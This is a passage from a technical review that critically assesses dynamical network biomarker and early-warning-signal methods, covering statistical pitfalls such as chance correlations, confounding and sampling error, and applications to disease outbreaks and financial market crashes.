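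A Bayesian network also cannot contain loops. Two genes that sustain each other's deviations, as members of a dominant group may, need an arrow in each direction, but the network allows only one. The method therefore cannot represent one of the main ways a system can lose stability.

Tong and colleagues reported accuracies of about 85 per cent on two standard test networks and recovered 14 of 24 known links in a third. Accuracy can look high here because it also counts every absent link that a method correctly leaves out. In stage I colon cancer, the method found 6 of 15 known links and drew 14 others that are not in the reference pathway. Its accuracy was 89 per cent, but drawing no links would have given 93 per cent.

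The method identifies directed links less accurately near a threshold. In a simulated network of 16 genes, it recovered 12 correct links far from the threshold and only 6 close to it. Tong and colleagues explain that the genes become so strongly correlated that the regression cannot separate their effects. When two predictors are correlated at 0.95, the estimated effect of each has about ten times the variance it would have if they were uncorrelated. Tong and colleagues treat the loss of correct links as a second warning signal, which is reasonable in a simulation. But the loss also means that the method is least able to establish direction just when the dominant group becomes recognisable.

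In the cancer data, this second signal is not very distinctive. For colon cancer, the method recovered 2 of 15 known links at stage IIB, which it identified as critical, and 2 at stage IV. For lung cancer, it found none of 12 at stage IIIB and one at stage IV. For thyroid cancer, it found 3 of 24 at stage II and 4 at each later stage. A difference of one link could easily be chance, and a stage with few patients would tend to give fewer correct links anyway.

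### Common causes that nobody measured

Even with a long time series, Granger causality and transfer entropy can point to an influence that does not exist. Suppose an unmeasured regulator u receives a new random value of variance 1 at each step. It affects gene A after one step and gene B after two, and each gene also has independent noise of variance 0.25. Gene A therefore reflects each value of u one step before gene B does. Adding A to the prediction of B reduces the error variance from 1.25 to 0.45, which gives a Granger causality of 1.02, slightly more than the value for the real influence of x on y. The Granger causality from B to A is zero, so the data seem to show a one-way influence of A on B, even though changing A would not affect B.

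If the analyst had measured u and included its past values in both predictions, the false arrow would disappear. Transfer entropy can detect non-linear relations, but it fails in the same way when a variable is missing. Gene studies almost always have missing variables, such as protein levels, hormones or the mix of cells in a sample. *Using prior knowledge from cellular pathways and molecular networks* states that conclusive evidence for a causal link usually requires an experiment that disturbs the system, even with high-quality time series and the Granger test.

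If researchers can measure all the important interactions, they can estimate the weights and calculate both eigenvectors. The producer-parasite experiment came close to this, and its results suggest that researchers can observe the dominant eigenvalue of an interaction matrix approach 1 before an ecosystem collapses. *Dynamical network stability analysis of multiple biological ages provides a framework* (2023) uses estimated weights to choose targets for treatment among several measures of ageing. In one simulation, an intervention at age 70 lowers one of these measures, PhysioAge, by ten years. The change then spreads to the other measures, with delayed and unexpected effects that are much easier to follow in the modes than in the measures. But if an unmeasured factor has distorted the estimated weights, the simulated effects of the treatment will be distorted too.

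A direct experiment would disturb one variable at a time slightly and wait until the fast modes have faded. The remaining movement is the slow mode, and its size after each disturbance gives one entry of the left eigenvector. In the original example, ten steps are enough to show that x matters and y does not. The Wnt experiments on lung tumours come closer to such an experiment than any analysis of correlations does, but the researchers did not intervene in genes outside the group for comparison.

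## False alarms, missed transitions and the value of correlations

A group of variables can give a useful warning of a transition without causing it, provided that false alarms and missed transitions are both rare. Both errors have several sources, some of which affect the composite index more than they affect a simple measure such as variance.

### Groups that arise by chance

In five samples, two unrelated genes with normally distributed values have a correlation above 0.88 in absolute value 5 per cent of the time. This false-alarm rate is tolerable for one pair chosen in advance, but 3,452 genes form almost six million pairs, and about 298,000 of these will exceed 0.88 by chance.

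The chance correlations also form groups. After we subtract a gene's average and rescale its five values, they define a direction in four-dimensional space, and the correlation between two genes is the cosine of the angle between their directions. If two genes' directions are both close to a third gene's, they are therefore also close to each other. Among 3,452 unrelated genes, each gene has a correlation above 0.97 in absolute value with about 21 others, and every pair of those 21 then has a correlation above 0.88 in absolute value.

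Such a group looks convincing because its average internal correlation is about 0.96, while unrelated genes in five samples have an average absolute correlation of 0.42. The ratio is about 2.3, close to the maximum of 2.4 for five samples.

Keeping only the most variable genes reduces the number of pairs, but it also favours genes whose measured variance is high by chance. Suppose all the genes have the same true variance and the analyst keeps the top 5 per cent, or 173 genes. Their measured variances will average about three times the true value, and about 744 pairs among them will still have correlations stronger than 0.88.

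More samples greatly reduce the number of chance correlations if the cut-off stays fixed. With ten samples, about 5,000 of the six million pairs exceed 0.88 by chance, and with twenty samples only about two do. In the diabetes study, however, the cut-off fell as the number of mice rose, so that 5 per cent of unrelated pairs always passed. Larger samples therefore made the chance correlations weaker but did not reduce their number.

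One remedy is to reshuffle whole samples among all the stages, as in the stricter test for the thyroid data, and to choose the best group and stage again after each reshuffle. The analyst should first subtract each stage's average from its samples. Otherwise the reshuffled stages will mix samples with different averages, which alone will give them a high index.

Reshuffling has little power in very small studies. With three animals at each of two stages, there are only 20 ways to divide the animals between the stages. The real division is one of the 20, so the share of divisions that score at least as high as the real one cannot be below 5 per cent. With five animals at each stage, there are 252 ways, and the minimum share is 0.4 per cent.

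The alternative is to find the group in some of the samples and calculate its index in others. In five new samples, the average correlation within the chance group would fall from 0.96 to 0.42, and the variances of the 173 selected genes would return to their true value. The number of groups in the original search no longer matters, because the analyst tests only one group on the new samples. However, this leaves fewer samples for the search. Held-out data also can't rule out a real pattern with another cause. If the mix of cell types differs between patients, it will produce the same correlations in both sets of samples.

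Repeated monitoring creates a similar problem. If each monthly check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, 46 per cent of years will contain at least one. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) requires three positive tests in a row before raising an alarm.

### A shock that reaches only the group

A pattern can be real, and appear again in new data, without any slowing of recovery. Suppose each member of a group has the value

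s·c + b + noise,

and each outsider has the value

b + noise.

Here b is a background influence that affects every variable, c is a shock that affects only the group, and s is the strength of that shock. The random terms are all independent, have variance 1 and take new values at every measurement, so no disturbance lasts until the next measurement, whatever the value of s.

The variance of a member is s² + 2, and the covariance of two members is s² + 1. The covariance of a member and an outsider is always 1. The composite index then simplifies to √2(s² + 1).

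| Strength of the shock, s | Standard deviation in the group | Correlation within the group | Correlation with outsiders | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 14 |

All three DNB conditions hold, and the index rises tenfold. Such a false alarm is a realistic danger in gene studies because genes in the same pathway often respond to the same hormone, infection or meal. The index also exaggerates the change, since the standard deviation alone rises only 2.3-fold.

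Comparing the group with outsiders does protect against shocks that reach the whole system. If c is absent and the standard deviation of b rises from 1 to 3, every correlation, inside and outside the group, rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The ratio of the correlations stays at 1, so the index rises only from 1.4 to 3.2.

With repeated measurements, the analyst could check autocorrelation, which is zero in this example. But that check fails if the shock persists between measurements. If c keeps 0.9 of its value from one measurement to the next, the lag-1 autocorrelation of each member rises from 0 to 0.74 as s rises from 0 to 3, although the members have no memory of their own.

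Recovery times measured by disturbing a member of the group and timing its return are more reliable. In the shared-shock example, the disturbance is gone by the next measurement at every value of s, while in a system with a dominant eigenvalue of 0.99, a disturbance to the slow mode takes 69 steps to halve. The experimenter should disturb several variables one at a time, because a variable that only follows a slow one returns quickly even when the system is close to its threshold.

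Slow recovery doesn't prove that a threshold is near, however. Masuda simulated a process in which a deviation x shrinks at the rate x/u, and raised u from 0.01 to 2. The recovery time equals u, so it became 200 times longer, and the variance rose in proportion. But the recovery rate, 1/u, never reaches zero, and the process has no threshold. Kendall's τ for the variance averaged 0.87, compared with averages of 0.68 to 0.84 in the paper's simulations that did approach a transition. A steady rise in variance is therefore poor evidence that a transition is coming.

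Masuda's solution is to test the shape of the rise in variance. Near a threshold, variance should grow as an inverse power of the remaining distance, so it rises more and more steeply. The test raises an alarm if this curve fits the data much better than a straight line does. It raised no alarms in 100 runs of the process without a threshold, or in 100 runs of a harvested population that declines smoothly. In seven set-ups that approached a transition, it raised an alarm in 93 to 100 per cent of runs.

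These are good results, but the test allows for only two shapes. If the shared shock in the example above grows at a steady pace, the variance, s² + 2, also curves upward, and the test could falsely indicate an approaching threshold. The test also needs a lot of data. Masuda used 100 almost independent readings at each of up to 50 values of the changing condition. He did not apply the test to real data, because experimental evidence that variance grows without limit near a threshold is still scarce.

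### Correlation under stress

Researchers had been studying joint changes in correlation and variance under stress long before 2012. Gorban, Tyukina and colleagues (2022), in *It is Useful to Analyze Correlation Graphs*, trace their own work to 1987. They draw networks in which the nodes are measured attributes of an organism and the links are the correlations between them. Their central finding is that correlations and variances tend to rise together when a population comes under stress. They regard the DNB method as a further development of this approach and consider its comparison of correlations inside and outside a group an important new tool.

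Gorban and colleagues discuss three possible mechanisms. The organisms may be approaching a bifurcation of some hidden system, which is the explanation the DNB method is based on. They may be approaching the limit of what they can survive. Or they may be using up a limited capacity to adapt on whichever factor is most pressing.

The adaptation mechanism can produce the correlations without a threshold. When one factor dominates, individuals differ mainly in how well they cope with it, so many of their attributes vary together. Once they have adapted to it, many factors matter and the attributes vary more independently. Gorban and colleagues illustrate this with Chinese universities. Large investments drove their early rise in the world rankings, but later progress depended on each university's culture and institutions.

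The algebra of this mechanism is the same as for the shared shock, except that c is now how badly the stress affects each individual. A high index would then mean that a population is under strain. That could still help a doctor, since strain may precede illness, but it would not mean that the patients are about to cross a threshold from which it is hard to return.

Gorban and colleagues think that all three mechanisms fit some of the data, at least qualitatively. Choosing between them is hard because each involves something that nobody has observed directly. They call the bifurcation explanation a "useful metaphor" for this reason. They favour their own theory but acknowledge that its "adaptation energy" cannot be measured directly either. They also point out that the explanations may overlap, because a single factor often dominates a system's behaviour near a bifurcation.

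### Do correlations improve the warning?

The composite index is more complicated than an average standard deviation, so the correlations in it should improve its warnings enough to justify including them. The best evidence against including them comes from *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, in which Yu, MacLaren and Masuda simulated four kinds of system on 23 networks. They changed a condition gradually until the first transition and, at each step, calculated several signals from five randomly chosen nodes.

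The simplest signal was the average of the five variances. Another was the average of all 25 entries in the table of variances and covariances for the five nodes. A third was the average of five random entries from the table for the entire network, most of which were covariances. The figures below give the change in Kendall's τ compared with variances alone, so negative values mean a less consistent warning.

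| Simulated system | Variances and covariances of five nodes | Five random entries |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes with two stable states | −0.15 | −0.65 |
| Species that help one another | −0.13 | −0.67 |
| Epidemic | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Gene regulation | −0.03 | −0.09 |

Using covariances made the warning worse in every system, though only slightly for gene regulation, where none of the signals worked well. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which other researchers have used as a signal, also did worse than the average variance.

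Sampling error explains much of this result. If two nodes have variances Cᵢᵢ and Cⱼⱼ and covariance Cᵢⱼ, an estimate of the covariance from L independent samples has the variance

(CᵢᵢCⱼⱼ + Cᵢⱼ²) / (L − 1).

With 100 samples, the standard error of a variance is 14 per cent of its value. For the covariance of two equally variable nodes with a correlation of 0.1, it is about 100 per cent. Averaging such uncertain covariances into the signal adds more noise than information. In a chain of four nodes, Yu and colleagues scored signals by how far they rise near the transition relative to their sampling error. When the end nodes received very little noise, their two variances gave a score of 7.8, and adding their covariance lowered it to 6.8.

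The same formula suggests that members of a DNB might do better than random nodes. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the covariance falls to 15 per cent, almost as low as for a variance. Yu and colleagues also tried the pairs of nodes with the highest correlations at the start of each simulation, and found no improvement. But the simulations start far from the threshold, where the most highly correlated variables can be the wrong ones, as in the three-variable example. Yu and colleagues mention DNBs in their introduction, both as a way of choosing nodes and as early-warning signals, but never calculate the composite index. They acknowledge that covariances from carefully chosen nodes might outperform variances.

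Even in a true dominant group, the gain would probably be small. Highly correlated variables repeat almost the same information. If m variables have equal variances and a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their variances is only as precise as averaging those of

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ²]

uncorrelated variables. For twenty genes with a correlation of 0.95, this comes to 1.1. An analyst who already knows the group therefore gains little from measuring all of it.

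Correlations are more useful for finding the group. A gene may fluctuate widely because its measurement is poor or because it responds to something unrelated to the disease. Ranking genes by variance would place it beside the members of the dominant group, but its low correlation with them would set it apart. A fair test should therefore check separately whether correlations help to select the right variables and whether the composite index of those variables gives better warning than their average standard deviation.

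### Choosing what to watch

Studies of sentinel nodes, which researchers choose to monitor because their fluctuations should give a good early-warning signal, address the selection problem more directly. In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) compared eight rules for choosing such nodes on 40 networks, with ten ways of approaching a transition. Their signal is the variance, across nodes, of each node's measurement minus its own baseline, so it needs only one measurement of each node at a time.

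No rule for choosing nodes clearly beat using all of them, and most rules did about as well as random choice. About 20 per cent of the nodes worked nearly as well as the entire network. This helps anyone who can't measure everything, but at first sight it counts against the idea that a few special variables give the best warning.

However, all eight rules used only measurements from far from the transition. They selected nodes by their baseline level or early variability, and neither has to be related to the slow mode. Bandara and colleagues also did not calculate the composite index, so their result is only weak evidence about groups selected near the threshold.

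Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, did select nodes near the transition. They simulated networks of 43 to 217 oscillators, which begin to move in step when their coupling is strong enough. They monitored only three to five oscillators in each network and applied Masuda's test to three signals: how much each oscillator fluctuates around its steady rotation, how closely the monitored oscillators agree, and how much that agreement varies over time. With so few oscillators, the variation in agreement gave a warning in at most 5 per cent of runs. For the other two signals, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the test detected the transition in advance.

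| Oscillators monitored | Individual fluctuations | Agreement between oscillators |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Selected at 90% of the critical coupling | 100% | 90% |
| Selected at 50% of the critical coupling | 88% | 56% |
| Those with the most links | 91% | 76% |
| Random | 82% | 38% |
| Those with the fewest links | 35% | 9% |

Selecting variables clearly matters here and works best close to the transition, as the DNB theory predicts. But in every small set, individual fluctuations gave a better detection rate than agreement, which fits the findings on variances and covariances. This is surprising because the transition consists of the oscillators coming into agreement.

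Kato and Masuda had to observe every node once near the transition to select the best ones, but in practice nobody would know when the transition was near. They also could not measure false alarms, because all their simulations led to a transition.

The right nodes to monitor also depend on the purpose. In *Observing network dynamics through sentinel nodes*, MacLaren, Barzel and Masuda (2025) looked for small sets of nodes whose average follows the average of the whole network. These sets tended to exclude the nodes with the most links. Nodes that behave unusually near a transition would be a poor choice for that task.

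### Transitions without a warning

A transition can also occur without a warning signal. Dablander, Pichler and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating critical transitions in psychological systems using early warning signals*, simulated a system with two stable states while varying the noise, the sampling frequency and the speed of approach to the transition. They found that the signals are very sensitive to noise and that whether they appear depends strongly on the details of the system. This contradicts the signals' reputation as generic indicators that work without a model.

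The simplest case of a missed transition is one caused by a single large shock. A storm that destroys the plants in a clear lake could turn the water turbid even if the phosphorus level is far below the threshold. The lake would recover quickly from small disturbances until the storm, so there would be no warning signal to detect.

Many ordinary shocks can have the same effect when they happen to add up. An example is the minimal equation dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b) with c = 1, a distance of 1 between the stable level a and the border b, and continual random shocks that give x a standard deviation of about 0.22 around a. The border is 4.5 standard deviations away, but Kramers' formula, a standard approximation, gives an average wait of only about 180 recovery times before x crosses it. Conditions stay the same during this time, so variance and autocorrelation should not rise. Halving the variance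 of the shocks would increase the average wait to about 5,000 recovery times.

Conditions can also change too fast for the variance to keep up. The variance takes time to rise as recovery slows, and it can keep pace only while the time left before the threshold is longer, roughly, than the recovery time. If the recovery rate falls steadily from 0.5 per step to zero over 1,000 steps, the variance can rise about 14-fold before it starts to lag. If the same fall takes 20 steps, the variance can only about double, and the analyst has at most 20 readings in which to notice. A system may even tip without reaching its threshold, if its stable state moves faster than the system can follow.

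Finally, the slow mode may barely affect the measured variables. In the three-variable example, when the dominant eigenvalue rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the standard deviation of the slow mode triples, but that of an outsider with a loading of 0.2 rises only from 1.70 to 2.16. An analyst who measured only such variables could easily mistake the increase for chance variation.

The DNB method deals well with hidden modes, because measuring thousands of variables makes it more likely that some of them have large loadings. It has no comparable remedy for large shocks or fast changes. A low index therefore means only that the measured variables show no slowing. A transition is still possible, so a doctor or regulator should not treat a low index as proof of safety.

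### Few independent readings

Even when a transition does give a warning, slow recovery makes the warning harder to measure, because successive readings are nearly the same. In the one-variable model with normally distributed shocks, squared deviations k steps apart have a correlation of λ²ᵏ. Adding up these correlations shows that, for estimating the variance, n readings are worth approximately

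n(1 − λ²) / (1 + λ²)

independent ones.

| λ | Independent readings in a series of 100 | Readings needed for the equivalent of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 167 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 953 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9,950 |

Measuring more often doesn't solve the problem, because the number of independent readings depends on how many recovery times the series covers. If the analyst takes readings twice as often at λ = 0.99, the series has 200 readings, but λ for the shorter interval rises to about 0.995, so the series is still worth only one independent reading.

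A short series also makes the variance look too small, because the system does not have time to move through its full range. At λ = 0.9, the true variance is 5.3, and the average estimate from 100 readings is 4.4. At λ = 0.99, the true variance is 50, but the average estimate is about 13. A nearly tenfold increase therefore looks about threefold. Filtering out slow trends removes more of the slow movement and makes the increase look smaller still.

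Measuring many comparable units at once avoids both difficulties, provided that the units fluctuate independently enough. Bandara and colleagues compared their signal from a single snapshot of a network with the variance of one node over up to 200 almost independent readings. The snapshot signal performed better in all ten scenarios. But their simulated nodes were all of the same kind and each had its own random shocks, whereas the members of a dominant group become almost perfectly correlated near the threshold. The method also needs a baseline for every node, measured when the system was far from its threshold, and this is rarely available for patients.

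## Uses in epidemics and financial markets

Health departments count cases in every district, and stock exchanges record every order. These records let researchers follow the same districts or traders through several outbreaks or market shocks, whereas most disease studies have to compare different patients. In epidemiology and finance, researchers call the leading group of variables a dynamical network marker (DNM).

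### Districts in an epidemic

Epidemics suit the theory well because they have a known threshold. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average, and a few cases arrive from elsewhere. The next generation of cases is about R times the present one plus the new arrivals, so R corresponds to λ in the one-variable model. One imported case leads to 2 cases in total at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Above R = 1, cases grow even without new arrivals. A warning based on slow recovery should therefore come before R passes 1.

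Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying pre-outbreak signals of hand, foot and mouth disease*, studied a common childhood infection in Japan. Their variables are the average weekly visits per clinic in each of 23 wards in Tokyo, 30 in Hokkaido and 11 in Osaka. As in the landscape method, they score each ward together with its neighbours. The score multiplies the weekly change in standard deviation by the sum of the changes in correlation inside and outside the neighbourhood. *Detecting early‐warning signals of influenza outbreak based on dynamic network marker* had already used this score for influenza in the same Tokyo wards. In Tokyo, a fivefold rise above the average of all earlier weeks triggers a mild warning, and an eightfold rise triggers a severe one.

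Zhang and colleagues define the outbreak as the week with the most visits in each year. On average, the warnings came five weeks before this peak. The method gave a warning for 9 of 10 outbreaks in Hokkaido and 5 of 7 in Osaka. The paper gives no count of false alarms but reports an AUC of 0.883 for Tokyo. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen period before an event scores higher than a randomly chosen calm period, so guessing gives 0.5. Two standard machine-learning methods scored 0.844 and 0.840 on the same records.

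The five weeks of warning are less impressive than they sound, because an outbreak starts long before its peak. If visits grow by half every week, so do their standard deviation in a five-week window and the weekly change in that standard deviation. After four weeks the score is about five times as high, even if the correlations change no faster than before. The warning could therefore come from an outbreak that is already growing. Zhang and colleagues point out that visits had not yet risen much when the warnings came, but early growth from a low level is easy to overlook. They also compare their method with Tokyo's official alert, which is triggered at five patients per clinic and which they consider too late. A fairer comparison would include a lower alert level, such as two patients per clinic.

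*A novel method to detect the early warning signal of COVID-19 transmission* (Li, Ma and Liu, 2022) uses daily new cases in the provinces or regions of five countries, and in 35 European countries together. A neural network forecasts each region's new cases for the next few days. An entropy score then measures how much the forecasts would change the fluctuations and correlations among neighbouring regions. The method gives a warning when the score differs from its earlier values at the 5 per cent significance level.

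Li and colleagues mostly judge the warnings against official statements and the later rise in cases. Their warning for Germany on 3 July 2021 came 48 days before the national disease control agency declared a new wave, and their warning for Canada on 22 July came 21 days before the chief public health officer's. But German cases began to rise in early July, so the lead was long mainly because the agency declared the wave late. In the Europe-wide data, the first warning came on 1 September 2020, although cases had been growing exponentially since July.

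The paper also lists R on the date of each national warning, with values from 0.81 to 1.04. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that the warnings came near the threshold. However, R stays close to 1 whenever cases neither surge nor vanish, so the values of R on days without a warning are needed for comparison.

The paper reports an AUC of 0.825 but not the number of false alarms. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each day, the 94 days of German data would produce four or five if the days were independent. The settings also differ by country, with forecasts using 10 to 24 days of data. The method needs 14 days of data for Germany, but the listed data begin only five days before the warning, so either the list omits the earlier data or one of the dates is wrong.

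*Forecasting the COVID-19 transmission in Italy based on the minimum spanning tree* reports an average warning time of two weeks for Italian regions between February and November 2020. Italy's first wave was already growing when the data began, so only the autumn wave could show whether the method gives a warning after a calm period.

### Traders on the Tokyo Stock Exchange

Most studies of markets use prices, which result from many people's decisions. In *Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability*, Ito, Hasada and colleagues (2026) used the orders and trades behind the prices on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from November 2019 to December 2020. The data include an anonymous identifier for each virtual server through which customers send orders. The researchers grouped servers that behaved similarly into 186 participants: 68 high-frequency traders, 25 brokers, 3 general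 investors and 90 of other types. A participant may therefore not correspond to a single firm.

Each trading day has two sessions of 150 minutes. For each participant and minute, Ito and colleagues measured the volume of orders or trades, how much the participant's traded securities overlapped with those of others, and how unevenly the participant's orders were spaced in time. They repeated this for different kinds of orders, such as purchases and sales. They then took the logarithm of the ratio of each minute's value to the previous minute's, and calculated the standard deviation of these logarithms in each session.

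The transitions are days when prices suddenly became more volatile. For each day, Ito and colleagues calculated the volatility of TOPIX, a broad index of Tokyo share prices, and divided it by the previous day's volatility. Leaving out consecutive days, they selected the five days with the highest ratios, which were 8 January, 25 February, 9 March, 13 March and 28 August 2020. This rule is objective, but a sudden rise in volatility is not necessarily a critical transition.

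The researchers chose the group using only the standard deviation, because the correlations were too noisy in a preliminary analysis, so the study tests only one of the three DNB conditions. For each of the five days, they used the other four to select up to ten participants whose fluctuations had risen most compared with the week before. They then checked whether these participants' fluctuations also rose before the omitted day. Testing a group on an event not used to select it is a clear improvement on most of the disease studies. It is still not a forecast, because the group for 8 January was selected entirely from later days.

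The group's fluctuations rose clearly before 8 January and 28 August. Before 25 February they rose sharply from a low level but reached only a modest peak. In March they varied too much to show a clear rise before either day. Ito and colleagues conclude that the method can detect early signals of large price movements several days ahead. They did not set an alarm threshold for the indicator, so there is no false-alarm rate.

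The timing of the signal depends on the smoothing. In the printed formula, each day's value is the average of that day and the next four days. If the group's fluctuations double on one turbulent day and are normal on all others, the smoothed value rises four days before the turbulence. So if Ito and colleagues used the formula as printed, a signal one to four days ahead already contains data from the turbulent day. If the formula is a misprint and the average covers the preceding days, this objection does not apply.

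This detail matters because in the two clearest cases, major news came from outside the market that day. Shortly before trading began on 8 January, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. On 28 August, news broke during the afternoon session that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe would resign. Traders' behaviour might show that a market is fragile and likely to overreact to news, but it can hardly predict the news itself.

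Ito and colleagues suggest another explanation for the first case, that traders may have been preparing for the settlement of certain futures and options on 10 January. Settlement days come every month, so it would be easy to check whether the indicator also rises before other settlement days. If so, the indicator may be detecting a routine event that usually passes without turmoil.

Many of the same participants appear in the groups for different days, which Ito and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. Some overlap is inevitable, because any two of the groups come from four-day sets that share three days. A broker that often appears in the groups is also central in the network of participants who trade the same securities. This makes the broker worth studying further, but a central participant could also be reacting to everybody else.

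In a separate analysis, Ito and colleagues compared each participant's fluctuations with changes in volatility over the whole period. A participant counted as a candidate for the group if the relation was significant at the 5 per cent level at one or more lags from one to five days, and was weaker afterwards. If the five tests were independent, 23 per cent of unrelated participants, or about 42 of the 186, would pass the first requirement by chance. The true number would be smaller because smoothing makes neighbouring lags similar, but a list of candidates alone is weak evidence.

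### Stocks and traded products

Spelta, Pecora and colleagues (2018), in *Transition drivers and crisis signaling in stock markets*, treat each stock as a variable. They use daily prices from 2005 to 2018 for the stocks in three indices, covering North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. They define a crisis as a fall in the index of at least 3 per cent in one version of the test and at least 4 per cent in the other.

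The study replaces the standard deviation in the composite index with the autocovariance, which is the variance multiplied by the lag-1 autocorrelation. For each date, it ranks the stocks by autocovariance over the previous one to four weeks, clusters the highest-ranked ones by correlation, and chooses the cluster with the highest index. The leading group can therefore change from day to day, so different stocks can lead different crises, but the study does not identify a lasting set of leaders.

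For North America, the indicator distinguished days in the month before a crisis from other days with an average AUC of 0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 for the original composite index. It also did better than three standard measures of financial risk. Smoothing the indicator raised the AUC further, but the smoothing method, local regression, normally uses both earlier and later values, and a regulator would not yet have the later ones.

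These scores are partly a result of large falls coming in clusters. In late 2008, for example, many days were both shortly after one fall and shortly before another. An indicator that only reacts to a crisis would therefore be scored as predicting the next fall. A stricter test would count only falls that follow at least a month of calm.

Spelta and colleagues also calculate how useful the indicator would be to a policymaker, depending on how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm. Their figures for the 3 per cent version imply that about 17 per cent of days fall in the period before a crisis, so a policymaker who never raised an alarm would be wrong on those days. If both errors matter equally, using the indicator at its best threshold reduces the share of wrong days to about 14 per cent. The indicator is most useful when missing a crisis is four times as bad as a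 false alarm, but even then it provides only about a third of the benefit of a perfect indicator.

*Detecting early signs of the 2007–2008 crisis in the world trade* (Saracco, Di Clemente and colleagues, 2016) analysed which countries exported which products each year from 1995 to 2010. From 2003 on, the pattern of exports increasingly resembled a random one. The most volatile groups of products gave the clearest early signs of the crisis, especially in developing countries, which supports the idea that some sectors show a coming change more clearly than others. But the study did not test the three DNB conditions, and because it covered only one crisis, it could not show how often similar changes occur without a crisis.

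### Changes instead of levels

Both Ito and Spelta calculate their indicators from changes, either from minute to minute or from day to day. This is standard practice in finance because it removes slow trends, but it also removes most of the effect of slow recovery. In the one-variable model with shocks of variance σ², the change from one step to the next has

variance = 2σ² / (1 + λ),

autocovariance = −σ²(1 − λ) / (1 + λ).

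The following values are for shocks of variance 1.

| λ | Standard deviation of the level | Standard deviation of the changes | Autocovariance of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | −0.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 1.03 | −0.05 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 1.00 | −0.005 |

As the system approaches the threshold, its level fluctuates more widely, but the changes from one step to the next become slightly smaller. If traders' activity or share prices follow this model, slow recovery cannot explain a rise in the standard deviation or autocovariance of these changes. Stronger shocks can, because doubling the standard deviation of the shocks doubles that of the changes and quadruples the changes' autocovariance.

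The result would be different if the changes themselves became more persistent. Spelta and colleagues argue that this happens before a crash, when positive feedback and herding make price movements increasingly follow earlier ones. Their indicator can't confirm this, because the autocovariance also rises when only the variance does. In a ten-day window, even unrelated returns have an autocovariance of about a quarter of their variance in absolute value, by chance. Reporting the autocorrelation separately would show whether persistence increased.

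This may also explain why their indicator did better than the original composite index. If the autocorrelation stays about the same, the autocovariance is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so volatility influences the indicator more relative to the correlations. The improvement would then agree with the simulations in which variances alone gave better warnings than variances combined with covariances.

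### Do markets slow down before a crash?

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) presents the strongest case that market crashes are not critical transitions. The study examined three American and two European stock indices over the last century. According to the University of Galway's *Cushioning the blow*, variability rose before every known crash, but autocorrelation never did.

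In the one-variable model, slower recovery would raise both the variance and the autocorrelation. Stronger shocks alone would raise the variance but leave the autocorrelation unchanged, which matches the data. Guttal and colleagues therefore propose that growing shocks push markets into a crash while the markets are still far from a threshold. Rising variability could still be a useful warning, but it would indicate stronger shocks rather than a loss of stability.

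In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) tested for slowing before the crashes of 1987, 1997, 2000 and 2008. They found evidence of it before the 1987 crash, but mixed results for the later three. These results give little support for a general warning signal.

A possible reply to Guttal and colleagues is that share prices resemble a random walk even in calm times, so their autocorrelation has little room to rise. Slow recovery close to a random walk could explain a modest rise in variability, but not a large one. If λ goes from 0.99 to 0.999, the autocorrelation increases by only 0.009, about the standard error of an estimate from a year of daily prices. With shocks of variance 1, the average estimate of the variance over a year would increase only from about 25 to 39, because the system moves so slowly.

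Another reply is that traders may take longer to return to their usual behaviour even if this does not appear in the price index. The Tokyo data are detailed enough to test this if researchers calculate the autocorrelation of each participant's activity as well as the standard deviation of its changes.

In *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets*, Gatfaoui and de Peretti (2019) look for a different signal. They treat ten European stock markets as nodes and link two of them if movements in one help predict movements in the other a day later. Before the 2007–2009 crisis, the markets flickered, switching rapidly in and out of linked clusters at different times. They report that their indicators can detect a transition about a year ahead, but their main sample, from 1998 to 2014, contains only three changes between the market phases they distinguish.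 Their findings also do not rebut Guttal and colleagues, because flickering does not require slow recovery.

The case against critical slowing down before market crashes is therefore stronger than the case for it. The DNB method could still find traders or stocks whose volatility rises early, but the theory of critical transitions does not yet explain why this would happen in markets.

### What made these systems measurable

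These studies were possible because the data contain many separate units, frequent readings and events with a date.

| Data | Units | Readings | Dated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, foot and mouth disease in Tokyo | 23 wards | Weekly | 10 yearly peaks |
| COVID-19 in Germany | 16 states | Daily | 1 official declaration |
| Tokyo Stock Exchange | 186 participants | Every minute | 5 turbulent days |
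| North American stocks | Up to 600 stocks | Daily | Index falls of at least 3 or 4 per cent |
| World trade | Countries and products | Yearly | 1 crisis |

The method needs many units because it compares a group of them with the rest. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they missed two of the seven outbreaks in Osaka because it has only 11 wards. The units also have to stay the same over time. Wards have fixed borders, but Ito and colleagues had to reconstruct their participants from server identifiers before they could measure anything.

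Readings are frequent enough if many are taken while the system changes. The 150 readings per session in Tokyo give a reasonable estimate of each participant's standard deviation, while five weekly readings give a poor estimate for a ward. World trade, with one reading a year, would have only five readings in the five years before a crisis.

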